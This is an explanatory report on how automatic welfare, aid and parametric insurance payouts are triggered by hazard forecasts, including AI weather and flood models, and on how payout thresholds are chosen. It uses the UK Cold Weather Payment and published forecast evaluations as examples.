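# Automatic welfare and insurance payouts triggered by AI hazard forecasts: how they fail, who checks them and who bears the error

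## How a forecast becomes a payment

Some welfare benefits, aid funds and insurance policies pay out by rule when a number, called the index, reaches a threshold that the designers chose in advance. The index may be a forecast river flow, an average temperature or an estimated crop yield. Nobody assesses individual cases. These schemes are meant to pay faster than ordinary disaster relief, in which agencies first assess needs and then raise funds. Pople and Coll-Black (2024), in *Adaptive Social Protection to Support Poor and Vulnerable People*, a World Bank case study, give that sequence as the main reason help often comes after the damage. AI models now supply some of the forecasts and loss estimates, although many well-documented schemes predate them.

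### The Cold Weather Payment

A clear example is the UK's Cold Weather Payment, a small, old scheme that gives people on low incomes £25 towards heating for each very cold week between 1 November and 31 March. Pensioners qualify if they receive Pension Credit, a top-up for those with little income. People on Universal Credit or the older working-age benefits must also meet a further condition, such as having a disability or a child under five. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs the scheme in England and Wales with the Met Office, the national weather service. Northern Ireland runs its own version, and Scotland replaced the payment in 2022.

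DWP describes the steps in *Background and methodology* (2026), a guide to its statistics on the scheme. Before the winter, the Met Office links every postcode district to one of 71 weather stations, taking account of hills, built-up areas, distance and the 30-year average winter temperature. DWP approves the list, which applies for the whole season. Every day the Met Office calculates each station's average temperature over the past seven days and forecasts the average for the next seven. If either average is 0°C or below, and DWP has not already paid for an overlapping period, the station has met the trigger. DWP then enters the location in its benefit systems, which send £25 to each eligible household in the linked postcodes.

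The trigger is the whole rule: the index, threshold, place, period and data source. An activation occurs each time the weather meets this rule and payment begins. The scheme also needs a payee list, the register of people who will receive money, for which DWP uses its own benefit records. According to the public guide *Cold Weather Payment*, eligible people do not have to apply, though they may have to tell the Jobcentre about a new baby. Anyone the computer misses can ask for a decision and appeal against a refusal.

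*The Social Fund Cold Weather Payments (General) Regulations 1988* define a day's temperature as the midpoint between its maximum and minimum, and base payment only on the average of seven daily figures. A week with daily figures of 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −1 and 0 averages about −0.1°C, so DWP pays. If the last day were 2 instead of 0, the average would be about 0.1°C and DWP would pay nothing.

A forecast alone has been enough to trigger a British cold weather payment since 1 November 1991, long before AI weather models. Hansard (1992), the record of Parliament, shows that the Met Office had forecast cold weeks at 23 stations by late January 1992. A minister gave the figure in reply to Andrew Smith, an MP who had also asked about the likely rate of error in the predictions.

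Forecasts even take precedence over measurements. DWP's *ADM Chapter L4*, the manual for staff who decide claims, gives an example with recorded cold on days 1 to 7 and forecast cold on days 7 to 13. The two periods share a day, so DWP makes one payment, for the forecast week. In another example, the station records cold on days 1 to 7 and 8 to 14, and the Met Office forecasts it for days 5 to 11. DWP then pays twice, for the forecast week and the last recorded week.

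Using a forecast allows an earlier decision to pay, but the money does not always arrive sooner. The forecast covers the coming seven days, while DWP allows up to 14 days for the £25 to arrive. A household may therefore have to turn up the heating and trust that the payment will follow, possibly a week after the cold has ended.

Spending varies greatly from one winter to the next. DWP's figures put it at £0.4 million in 2021-22 and £139.8 million in 2022-23, some 350 times as much, although Scotland had left the scheme by then. At £25 each, that is about 16,000 payments in the first winter and 5.6 million in the second. Spending was £114.3 million in 2017-18, £0.3 million in 2019-20 and £98.8 million in 2020-21. DWP does not track the exact number of payments during the winter, because of the time and cost. Anyone who wants a running total has to multiply the activations at each station by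 a start-of-season estimate of how many people there qualify. Spending estimates made this way have come close to the final accounts. The largest gap was £4.4 million, in 2017-18.

It is harder to tell whether AI helps produce the forecast. The Met Office said in its 2026 statement *Exploring future forecasting* that its forecasts are based on physics-based modelling, in which supercomputers solve the equations that govern the atmosphere. Its scientists are assessing WeatherNext 3, a Google model that learns weather patterns from past records, but only in experimental settings. The Met Office also says it is still developing FastNet, an AI model, with the Alan Turing Institute. However, the trade magazine Meteorological Technology International reported in August 2026 that the Met Office has long used machine learning in its forecasting process, though it runs no purely AI-based model in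 its operational forecasts.

The Met Office also uses a system called IMPROVER, described by Sop, Evans and colleagues, to turn several forecasts into probabilities and blend them. We can safely rule out a forecast from an AI model alone, but DWP does not identify the model or blend behind the seven-day station averages, so nobody outside can establish whether machine learning adjusts them.

### Four kinds of scheme

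The Cold Weather Payment is a forecast-triggered benefit, in which a state pays people whose details it already holds. Anticipatory cash is also triggered by a forecast and goes to people before the hazard arrives, but it usually comes from an aid fund.

In July 2020 the World Food Programme, the UN's food agency, used forecasts of upstream water flow on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh to send cash to households before a flood. Pople and Coll-Black describe two stages. The first started preparations ten days before the predicted flood, and the second released the cash five days before the peak. These ten and five days are lead times, the time between a forecast and the hazard it predicts. More than 23,000 very poor households each received 4,500 taka by mobile money, about two weeks' spending on food. Pople and Coll-Black do not attribute the forecasts to AI.

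The money for Bangladesh came from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF), the largest financier of this sort of aid. CERF (2025) reserves it for shocks with a return period (the average interval between events of at least a given severity) of roughly three to five years, which excludes ordinary seasonal hardship. CERF pays UN agencies, which may then hand out cash or goods such as tents, water tanks and medical supplies. When forecasts of Hurricane Melissa met the trigger for Cuba on 24 October 2025, activation took four minutes and released $4 million to five agencies. Families still had to wait for the agencies to reach them.

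Parametric insurance pays a pre-agreed sum when an index crosses a threshold, whatever the actual loss. A household or farmer can hold such a policy, and the insurer pays them without inspecting the damage. The payee list includes only people who bought cover or had it bought for them.

Governments buy parametric insurance too. Pople and Coll-Black recommend it for rarer, more severe disasters, along with other market instruments and contingent loans. They recommend reserve funds for frequent disasters and humanitarian appeals as a last resort. The insurance payout goes to the state, which must then find and pay the people affected, and Pople and Coll-Black consider this a continuing difficulty.

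| Kind of scheme | Typical index | Who pays | Who receives | How automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast-triggered benefit | Seven-day average temperature, forecast or recorded (Cold Weather Payment) | The state | People on its benefit records | Runs through to the household, normally without a claim |
| Anticipatory cash | Forecast river flow, storm track or rainfall | An aid fund, through agencies | People in the area at risk | The fund may release money by rule; agencies then deliver it |
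| Parametric insurance for households | Rainfall, temperature, wind or estimated crop yield | An insurer | The policyholder | The policy fixes the sum in advance; payment steps vary by contract |
| Parametric insurance for governments | A measured hazard or an estimated loss | An insurer or risk pool | The government | At most as far as the treasury; officials then distribute the money |

### Forecasts, measurements and modelled losses

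These schemes differ in what their index describes. A forecast trigger acts before the hazard happens, so it can deliver money early, but the forecast can be wrong about whether the hazard will come at all. Designers can check when a trigger would have paid out by testing it on hindcasts, which are forecasts for past dates made with a current model.

A measurement trigger is met only once a thermometer, river gauge or satellite has recorded the hazard. The part of the Cold Weather Payment rule that uses recorded temperatures works this way. The satellite-based trigger that the government of Niger used for drought payments in 2022 is broadly similar, and Pople and Coll-Black mention no AI in it. A measurement trigger can still bring help early if hardship builds slowly. In Niger, cash payments began four months before the usual humanitarian aid because poor rains are detectable well before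 food runs short.

The third sort of index is a modelled loss, which is a computer's estimate of what the measured hazard cost. Suppose a storm hits two districts, one with buildings worth $400 million and the other with buildings worth $200 million. The model assumes that winds of the recorded strength destroy 10% of the value in the first district and 5% in the second, which gives a loss of $40 million plus $10 million, or $50 million. A policy with a threshold of $45 million would pay. If the model had assumed 8% in the first district, the total would have been $42 million and the policy would have paid nothing for the same storm. A modelled loss is closer than wind speed to what the buyer cares about, but it depends on assumptions that instruments at the scene can't confirm on the day.

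One trigger can draw on several sources. In October 2025, CERF's trigger for Haiti used the official storm track from the US National Hurricane Center, which Haiti's own weather unit confirmed, and a separate rainfall product. For floods in Nigeria that September, CERF used river forecasts from the Global Flood Awareness System, and for drought in Guatemala it used forecasts and historical data from the national weather institute. CERF does not attribute any of these three forecast-based triggers to an AI model, though one may have contributed at an earlier stage.

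AI can be used at several points before the index is calculated. The Met Office lists four stages of forecasting where it could help: checking observations and filling gaps in them, running the simulation or replacing parts of it, correcting the output, and turning the result into advice for particular users. The first stage can affect even a trigger based on measurements, because any value that software fills in is an estimate. Where the trigger is a modelled loss, a machine-learning model might also estimate the crop yield or the damage.

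AI could also help choose who gets paid. Pople and Coll-Black note growing interest in using machine learning and mobile phone data to find the households that need help, although researchers are still refining the methods.

The final comparison doesn't need AI. The Cold Weather Payment rule checks whether a number is at or below zero, and it would work the same way whether the number came from a thermometer, a physics model or a neural network. An error in an AI model can therefore affect the payment, and the recipient can't tell from the payment where the number came from.

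### False alarms, missed events and basis risk

A false alarm is an activation after which the predicted hazard does not occur in the place paid. Suppose the Met Office forecasts an average of −0.5°C for the coming week at Heathrow, the station for most of London, and DWP pays. Mild air then arrives on the third day and the station records an average of 2°C, so DWP has paid for a cold week that did not happen. A trigger based on sound measurements cannot cause a false alarm, because payment comes only after the hazard has occurred.

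A missed event is a damaging hazard for which the index never reaches the threshold, so nobody is paid. A flood scheme might base its payments on a river gauge upstream of a town. If a cloudburst over the town floods 300 houses while the river at the gauge stays low, the scheme does not pay.

Basis risk is the chance that a payout does not match the recipient's loss. It remains even when the forecast is perfect and every instrument works. For the postcode district CA8, in the north of England, the temperature is measured at Carlisle, 14 km to the west. In a letter to the local MP, DWP (2025) quoted the Met Office's finding that the whole district is colder than its station: the winter average is 4.7°C at Carlisle, about 4°C in Brampton, where most residents live, and 3.5°C in the village of Gilsland. When a week averages 0.5°C at Carlisle, the average in Gilsland could easily be below freezing,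 and residents there would pay for the extra heating themselves.

The Met Office nonetheless advised keeping the link. The alternative stations, Redesdale and Shap, are more than three times as far from Brampton as the linked station. Redesdale is also across the Pennines, and Shap is much colder than most of the district. Linking CA8 to Shap would have caused the opposite error, with payments in weeks when Brampton stayed above zero. Basis risk includes unneeded payments like these, as well as £25 payments to people who had no extra heating to pay for.

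### Scale, and how much of it is automatic

Anticipatory action, the wider practice that includes anticipatory cash, is growing quickly. In 2025 organisations activated their plans 146 times in 54 countries, released almost $120 million and reached 9.6 million people, according to the Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026). The Hub, a network that gathers data from the agencies involved, counted 262 active frameworks (its term for pre-agreed plans), up from 154 the year before. It had counted 47 activations in 2022, 98 in 2023 and 121 in 2024. Funding grew more slowly than the number of activations in 2025, from $110.7 million the year before, so the average activation released somewhat less money.

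The Anticipation Hub's *Notes for Tables A1 A2 and A3* explains that the 9.6 million people reached include those who received an early warning, whom some humanitarian organisations do not regard as direct beneficiaries. Far fewer people may have received money, although cash and vouchers were among the most frequent forms of help. Where an agency reported a range, the compilers used the midpoint, and where it counted households, they multiplied the number by the average household size.

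Not every activation is an automatic payout. The Anticipation Hub's *Table A1. Activations in 2025* (2025) includes any case in which an organisation released funds on the basis of a forecast "or risk assessment" and acted before the hazard or its peak. A risk assessment can involve a good deal of human judgement. Some of the 262 frameworks also have no pre-agreed sum, so their managers decide the amount according to what is available. Even when the trigger is firm, people usually carry out the process. An aid worker interviewed in allAfrica's *How Anticipatory Action Helps People Prepare As Extreme Weather Strikes* said that staff send out an activation notice once forecasts reach the threshold, and that this notice unlocks the funds.

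There seems to be no published count of fully automatic schemes in aid or insurance. The Cold Weather Payment and its Northern Irish copy come closest to being fully automatic, since a single rule links the recorded or forecast temperature to the payment each household receives. People at the Met Office still notify a DWP support team, which notifies the local offices, but none of them judges whether a particular household was cold.

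## How AI models forecast hazards, and where they go wrong

Unlike the Met Office, some forecasters run purely AI-based models every day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies national weather services across Europe, runs AI models alongside its physics-based one. It brought the second version of its AI models into service on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). Google runs an AI model for rivers. The errors of AI models differ by hazard and lead time.

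### From past weather to a forecast

Every weather model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at points on a grid around the globe. A physics-based model then solves equations to predict what happens next, while an AI model uses a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that developers tune on past weather.

Forecasting networks are usually trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather that combines old observations with a weather model. The network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts its state a few hours later, typically six. A training program compares each prediction with the ERA5 record and adjusts the network to reduce the error, repeating this across decades of weather. ECMWF trained its current AI ensemble on ERA5 for 1979 to 2022, then fine-tuned it on its own operational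 data for 2018 to 2024.

The network takes the current state and predicts the state six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as its next input. Forty such steps give a ten-day forecast, and any error in an early step carries into the later ones.

The main advantage of AI models is that they need far less computing power. An AI model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, while a physics-based model needs a supercomputer (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*). But most AI models still depend on a physics-based system for their starting state, so their forecasts are not fully independent of physics-based ones.

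### Why extremes come out too mild

Developers have often trained these networks to minimise the average squared error. Suppose that, five days ahead, a town has an even chance of 30°C or 40°C. A forecast of 40°C is right half the time and ten degrees off the other half, so its average squared error is 50. A forecast of 35°C is always five degrees off, so its average squared error is 25. Training therefore pushes the network towards 35°C. That forecast would not trigger a payout with a threshold of 38°C, despite a 50% chance that the town will exceed it.

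This smoothing gets worse with lead time, because the range of possible outcomes widens. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (Decancq, Mortier and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case in FuXi, a Fudan University model that uses separate networks for days 0–5, 5–10 and 10–15. The fine detail in its temperature maps drops sharply between day 10 and day 11, when the last network takes over. Over most of the globe, its 10- to 15-day forecasts vary 25% to 75% less than real temperatures.

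A single run of a physics-based model follows one possible course of the weather rather than averaging over many. It may show a heatwave at full strength, or put one in the wrong place.

The remedy is an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each describe one possible outcome. ECMWF has long run a physics-based ensemble of 50 members, and newer AI models now produce ensembles too. Google DeepMind's GenCast makes each member by starting from random noise and refining it into a plausible weather pattern. Its successor, WeatherNext 2, is trained to minimise a score for the whole ensemble, which is the average distance between the members and the real outcome, minus half the average distance between two members picked at random. In the town above, a forecast of 35°C scores 5 whatever happens. An ensemble with half its members at 30°C and half at 40°C scores 5 minus 2.5, or 2.5. Training on this score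 favours a realistic spread over a single average forecast, and a scheme can then see that half the members exceed 38°C.

### The test on record-breaking weather

The best-known test of AI models on extremes comes from Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Science Advances, 2026). They tested how well the models forecast weather more extreme than anything in their training data. For each calendar month in each of 244,450 land grid cells, up to about 28 km across, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. Any later value beyond these limits counted as a record, so a temperature could be a record for March without being especially hot for July.

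The study's data for 2020 contain 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one grid cell at one of two times of day, so a single three-day heatwave across 100 cells could produce up to 600 records. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and suggest correcting for it in later work. They left out rainfall because ERA5 is less reliable for it, so their results do not apply directly to flood or drought triggers.

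They tested GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi, along with operational versions of the first two. They compared these with ECMWF's HRES, a single high-resolution forecast from its physics-based model. Across all weather in 2020, the AI models did better than HRES on wind, and all except Pangu-Weather did better on temperature at most lead times. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The gap was widest in the first few days, when a scheme would normally make its final decision to pay.

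The AI models underpredicted temperatures in hot records, and the error grew almost linearly with the margin over the old record. They made cold records too mild in the same way, and they predicted too few records of every kind. The pattern was the same in 2018 and across seasons and climate zones. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data, and advised against relying on AI models alone for early warning and disaster management.

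GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi belong to an older generation of models, from around 2023. Each gives a single forecast, so some of the underprediction comes from the averaging described above. Zhang and colleagues recognised this but expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble, because ensembles learn from the same past weather.

### How much of the shortfall is real

Part of the dispute is about how to score the models. If researchers score a model only on days when a record occurred, a model that predicts records every day is not penalized for its false alarms. Zhang and colleagues ran extra checks to address this problem, including one limited to cases where both models had forecast a record, and HRES still performed better.

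*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 2022 forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, HRES and Microsoft's Aurora. HRES usually did best when the score covered only record-breaking events that happened. When the score also counted false alarms, the AI models did better than HRES at longer lead times. This second score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. A relief fund that fears missed disasters more than wasted payments might want the opposite weighting.

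*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) instead corrects each model's forecasts statistically before measuring how much useful information they hold. A forecast that is always two degrees too cool on hot days, for example, can still be very useful if its users know about the error. With forecasts corrected this way, GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, even for record-breaking events.

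There is also reason to doubt the soft cap. If the best possible average forecast is 38°C on each of 1,000 days, it will be three degrees too low on the days that reach 41°C and five degrees too low on those that reach 43°C. The error grows with the extreme because the hottest days were picked out afterwards. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and concludes that growing underprediction does not prove that AI models cannot go beyond past extremes. Whatever its cause, the underprediction remains a practical problem for a trigger that uses the single forecast uncorrected.

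### Heat forecasts from newer models

Two October 2026 studies tested AI ensembles directly, and both found that, contrary to expectation, the ensembles did not fail on heat as the older models had. Wessel and colleagues compared GenCast and WeatherNext 2 with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022, at lead times of up to five days. Three days ahead, the AI ensembles' probabilities for record heat had errors 21% and 24% smaller than the physics-based ensemble's. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast.

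In the heatwave of 19 July 2022, London's temperature exceeded the forecasts of all 50 members of the physics-based ensemble, even 12 hours ahead. At the same lead time, the AI ensembles, especially GenCast's, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

Those figures come from comparing the forecasts with ECMWF's own estimate of conditions in each grid cell. The AI lead shrinks when the forecasts are compared with thermometer readings at 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles completely missed 50% to 52% of station records, meaning that no member forecast a temperature that high, while the physics-based ensembles missed 62% to 63%. A forecast for a whole grid cell probably misses local hot spots. The AI models' advantage was also smaller over Africa than over Asia or the Americas, which matters for aid funds.

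Simple statistical correction reduced the share of records that the physics-based ensemble missed entirely to between 9% and 16%, about as low as for the AI models. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often. Wessel and colleagues still rate the AI ensembles higher overall, because those ensembles' probabilities matched how often records occurred.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on a coarser grid, with lead times of two to ten days. They also moved the threshold beyond the old record in steps to see whether the AI advantage would disappear. For heat, the advantage grew. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles' errors were 18% to 34% smaller at the old record and 55% to 62% smaller far beyond it. The second range deserves caution because only 28 cases were that hot. Ten days ahead, the advantage at the old record fell to between 2% and 10%. Results were mostly good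 for cold and mixed for wind.

Much of the gain for heat came from fewer false forecasts of record temperatures. For WeatherNext 2, two days ahead, the drop in false alarms accounted for about 99% of the improvement at the old record. When records did occur, its full range of predicted temperatures was about 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. A scheme that used it might therefore save money on false alarms without catching more heatwaves.

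The studies disagree about how often the physics-based ensemble predicts records. Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted them too rarely, whereas Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted the most extreme ones about eight times too often. The two studies used different grids, baselines and reference data. The choice of reference data matters a great deal, because even after the event, two respected datasets often disagree about whether a place broke its record. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational data, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

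*Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to July 2026* (Magnusson, 2026) compares ECMWF's operational AI and physics-based forecasts for Heathrow on 26 May and Angers, France, on 24 June. In the last few days before each date, the AI forecasts were warmer than the physics-based ones and closer to the observed temperatures. The AI ensemble also gave a stronger signal of the heat five to eight days ahead. These are only two cases, and the AI model ran too warm over Germany.

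The model still produces output only every six hours, which is too infrequent to estimate a day's highest and lowest temperatures, the two figures the Cold Weather Payment needs. Magnusson also reports that the model still lacks the hindcasts that some of ECMWF's warning products require. ECMWF (2026) found that, in mountainous areas in winter, its AI model performed worse than its physics-based one at five days ahead. Outside researchers cannot check every competing model. Zhang told Physics World that some of the newest belong to large technology companies and are not public.

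Heat forecasts weaken quickly beyond ten days. Decancq and colleagues tested six single-forecast AI models on six major heat events since 2021. ECMWF's AI model was the best of the six at finding extreme heat, but it caught only 17.7% worldwide ten days ahead and 11.2% fifteen days ahead. ECMWF's physics-based model caught more. The AI forecasts still had some value, because when a model did predict extreme heat, temperatures were above average in roughly 70% to 95% of cases. That might justify checking a payee list and warning staff, but it is a weak basis for releasing a large sum.

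### Floods in rivers with and without gauges

Forecasting a flood requires estimating river flow from rainfall, and that flow depends on the land as well as the weather. Google's Flood Hub, a public forecasting service, makes this estimate with a neural network. According to Hunt (2026), in *Ask a Scientist*, it covers 150 countries where more than 2 billion people live. Many rivers in those countries have no gauge.

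*Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) describes the current model. It learns from past river flows at close to 16,000 gauges, according to Google Research's *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally*. Its inputs for each river basin are 92 facts about the land, such as slope, soil, forest cover and population density, and daily rain and temperature. The weather data come from satellites, rain gauges, ECMWF's physics-based forecast and GraphCast. The model processes a year-long sequence of weather data, so its forecasts can account for soaked ground or melting snow, and predicts the river's average flow for each of the next seven days.

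One network covers all the rivers, so it can learn, for example, that heavy rain runs off steep, bare slopes faster than off flat forest. For a river without a gauge, Google supplies the same kinds of data about the land and local weather, and the network estimates the flow from what it learned elsewhere. Google has also published simulated past flows and hindcasts for more than a million locations, which scheme designers can use to test a trigger on rivers that nobody has measured.

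Cohen and colleagues tested the model on 1,223 basins. Google Research's *The next chapter in flood resilience* identifies it as the model now running on Flood Hub. Where the model had learned from the river's own gauge, its forecast six days ahead was about as good as the previous version's estimate for the same day. Without a gauge, the gain was only one day. Aid schemes often work where gauges are scarce, so they may get only the smaller gain.

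The result is also limited evidence about flood forecasts. The researchers used the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which compares a model's squared errors with those from always predicting the river's average flow. A perfect model scores 1, and one no better than the average scores 0. The score covers the whole record of flow, so a model can score well by predicting ordinary rises and falls even if it gets the height of a rare flood wrong. Cohen and colleagues also scored only the average of the range of flows that the network predicts. An average may not show a serious chance of a flood, just as 35°C did not show the chance of 40°C.

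The river model is poorly suited to flash floods, because a daily average can hide a two-hour torrent and a street can flood far from any river. Google has built a separate model for flash floods in urban areas. According to Google's *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?*, it uses the past seven days of weather and a forecast for the next 24 hours to predict the probability of a flash flood. Forecasting only a day ahead leaves very little time to pay people before a flood.

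Google's flash flood model learned from news reports instead of river gauges. Google Research's *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* restricts it to areas with more than 100 people per square kilometre, where reports are more common, so it misses many rural floods. The shortage of reports also makes false alarms hard to count. When Google's researchers checked 100 alerts on each continent, many of the apparent false alarms were real floods missing from the news data. An insurer would struggle to set a fair price, or an aid fund a budget, with such uncertain figures.

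### Drought, months ahead

Drought builds over weeks or months, so a forecast has to cover a whole season's rainfall. This is very hard because small errors in the estimate of the atmosphere's starting state grow until, after about two weeks, no model can predict the weather on a particular day. Beyond that, predictability comes mostly from conditions that change slowly, such as sea temperature and soil moisture. These can make a dry season more likely, but they don't determine how much rain will fall in one district.

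The AI weather models that Decancq and colleagues tested were built for forecasts of up to about ten days and did not include sea temperature, soil moisture, snow or vegetation. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* lists physically impossible patterns that can appear in its current AI ensemble's forecasts after about ten days, particularly over high ground.

Magnusson reports that ECMWF's established long-range forecasts captured Europe's dry pattern in the summer of 2026 reasonably well two and three weeks ahead. At six weeks they showed only a weak signal, a contrast between dry central Europe and wet western Scandinavia. ECMWF is still developing an AI system for this range. Farmers would want much more than six weeks' warning before planting.

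Few results exist for AI forecasts over longer periods. Zhang and colleagues cite a seasonal AI model that poorly predicted unusual values of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that affects Europe's winters, when those values lay outside its training data. Pedersen (2026), in *CERES*, describes a system that estimates the risk of a food crisis 90 days ahead in 43 countries. It uses measured rainfall and vegetation, plus conflict, food prices and surveys, so it is not a drought forecast. Pedersen, who founded the company that sells subscriptions to the system, chose its weights by hand. In an initial check, it flagged all four past crises, but he already knew about them when he set the weights. He says the result is not evidence that the system can predict future crises.

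Errors in shorter-range rainfall forecasts can also stop a drought scheme from paying out when it should. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (Aitken, Tippett and colleagues, 2026) describes a "drizzle" bias in several leading AI models, which predict a little rain on days that turn out dry. An index that counted dry days in these forecasts would be too low, so a real dry spell might not trigger a payout. Aitken, Tippett and colleagues also warn that a hindcast can make an AI model look more accurate than it is if it covers years the model trained on. Checking the hindcast against different rain gauges from those years doesn't solve this, because they recorded the same weather.

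For now, a drought scheme is on firmer ground with rain that has already failed to fall, as in Niger's 2022 scheme.

### From a forecast error to a payment error

From Biegert and colleagues' results, we can work out how a simple trigger that pays when the forecast exceeds the old heat record would perform with each model. The table converts their percentages into counts per 1,000 records that occurred in 2022, combining forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

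| Model | Records forecast | Correct | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 1,521 | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 599 | 301 | 699 | 298 |
| Aurora (AI) | 380 | 268 | 732 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 366 | 184 | 816 | 182 |

With HRES, the scheme would catch about half the records, but almost two-thirds of its payments would be false alarms. With Aurora, most payments would be justified, but nearly three-quarters of the records would trigger no payment. Biegert and colleagues found that the models held broadly similar amounts of information, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. Much of the difference comes from how readily each model predicts an extreme. Replacing HRES with Aurora while keeping the same threshold would therefore avoid many false alarms but miss more events.

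Most schemes do not require a record-breaking hazard to pay out. CERF, for example, targets shocks that occur every three to five years, and AI models' training data includes many of these. Underprediction also does little harm to a yes-or-no trigger when the hazard is far above the threshold. If the threshold is 38°C and the real temperature is 45°C, a forecast of 41°C still releases the money. Underprediction is most harmful when the hazard only just qualifies, or when the size of the payment rises with the forecast severity.

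An underpredicted extreme can also make a payment late. Suppose a scheme pays out when the forecast reaches 40°C and needs three days to get cash to people. A heatwave will peak at 42°C, but the forecast peak is 38.5°C five days ahead, 39.6°C three days ahead and 40.3°C two days ahead. The cash arrives a day after the peak, yet the scheme's records will show a successful activation. If the peak were 40.5°C and the forecast never rose above 39.8°C, nobody would receive anything.

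## Setting the threshold that releases the money

With a threshold of 39.5°C instead of 40°C, the scheme would have paid in time for the heatwave that peaked at 42°C, but it would also pay in more summers when no severe heat follows. Designers can compare candidate thresholds by applying them to a hindcast and counting how often each would have failed to pay in time and how often it would have paid when no severe heat followed.

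### Counting hits and false alarms

For a flood scheme, each year in the hindcast has one of four outcomes.

| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger met | Hit | False alarm |
| Trigger not met | Miss (a missed event) | Correct non-payment |

The hit rate is the share of floods for which the scheme would have paid:

hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

The false alarm ratio is the share of activations that no flood followed:

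false alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms)

Both measures leave out the years in which the scheme rightly paid nothing. Counting those years would make a bad trigger look accurate. If floods occurred in five of 25 years, a scheme that never paid would be right 80% of the time but would miss every flood.

Suppose a fund covers one river, and its 25-year hindcast contains 5 floods, each in a different year. An activation pays 10,000 households $100 each, or $1 million in total. The designers test a low threshold and a high one.

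| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 4 | 3 |
| False alarms | 4 | 1 |
| Misses | 1 | 2 |
| Hit rate | 4/5 = 80% | 3/5 = 60% |
| False alarm ratio | 4/8 = 50% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Activations | 8 | 4 |
| Total cost over 25 years | $8 million | $4 million |

The low threshold catches one more flood than the high threshold but costs twice as much. It costs an average of $2 million per flood caught, against about $1.3 million for the high threshold. The extra flood alone costs $4 million to catch, because the fund has to make four more payments.

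The low threshold also makes the fund pay more often, about once every three years instead of once every six. A fund that receives $160,000 a year can afford only the high threshold.

A hit should count only if the forecast leaves enough time to deliver the money. If staff need three days and one of the low threshold's four hits came only a day before the flood, the threshold's useful hit rate is 60%, although the fund still spends the $1 million.

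### When an uncertain forecast justifies paying

To choose between the thresholds, the designers have to decide how much good a payment does. Let p be the probability of a flood. Let v1 be the value of a dollar paid early if the flood comes, v0 its value if no flood comes, and w the value of keeping the dollar for another use. The expected value of paying is

p × v1 + (1 − p) × v0

The fund should pay when this is greater than w. Subtracting v0 from both sides gives p × (v1 − v0) > w − v0, so the rule is to pay when

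p > (w − v0) / (v1 − v0)

The rule applies only when w, the value of keeping the money, lies between v0 and v1. If w is below v0, the fund should pay out whatever the forecast. If w is above v1, the fund should never pay early.

Suppose a dollar paid early is worth $1.80 if a flood follows (v1), $1.00 if no flood follows (v0) and $1.20 if the fund keeps it (w). These values are invented, and a real fund would need field evidence on what early cash achieves. The cut-off is then (1.2 − 1.0)/(1.8 − 1.0), or 25%. The low threshold triggers four extra payments of $1 million each, and a flood follows one of them. That is also 25%, so the two thresholds are equally good. The four payments produce benefits worth $1.8 million in the flood year and $1 million in each of the other three, or $4.8 million in total. Keeping the $4 million is also worth $4.8 million.

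A small change in the values breaks the tie. If v1 is 2.0, the cut-off falls to 20% and the low threshold is better. If w is 1.3, the cut-off rises to 37.5% and the high threshold is better.

The cut-off should be compared only with the extra activations that the low threshold adds. Half of all eight activations under the low threshold are hits, well above the 25% cut-off, but most of those hits would have happened under the high threshold anyway.

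The cut-off is low because cash is still useful to a poor household when no flood comes. A false alarm loses only $0.20 of value per dollar, while a hit gains $0.60, so one hit makes up for three false alarms. If the fund instead sends supplies that are useless without a flood (v0 = 0), and the other values are unchanged, it should wait until the probability of a flood exceeds 67%.

The rule requires a probability, which the scheme can get from an ensemble. The Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), the EU's worldwide river forecasting service, has 51 ensemble members. UN-SPIDER, a UN programme on the use of satellite data in disasters, explains that GloFAS counts the members that exceed a given flow, so 25 of the 51 make a probability of about 49%. A trigger based on GloFAS can therefore need two thresholds, one for the flow and one for the share of members that must reach it. With a 25%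 cut-off, 13 members would have to reach the flow. Designers have to check in the hindcast that floods followed such forecasts about a quarter of the time, because otherwise the share is not a true probability.

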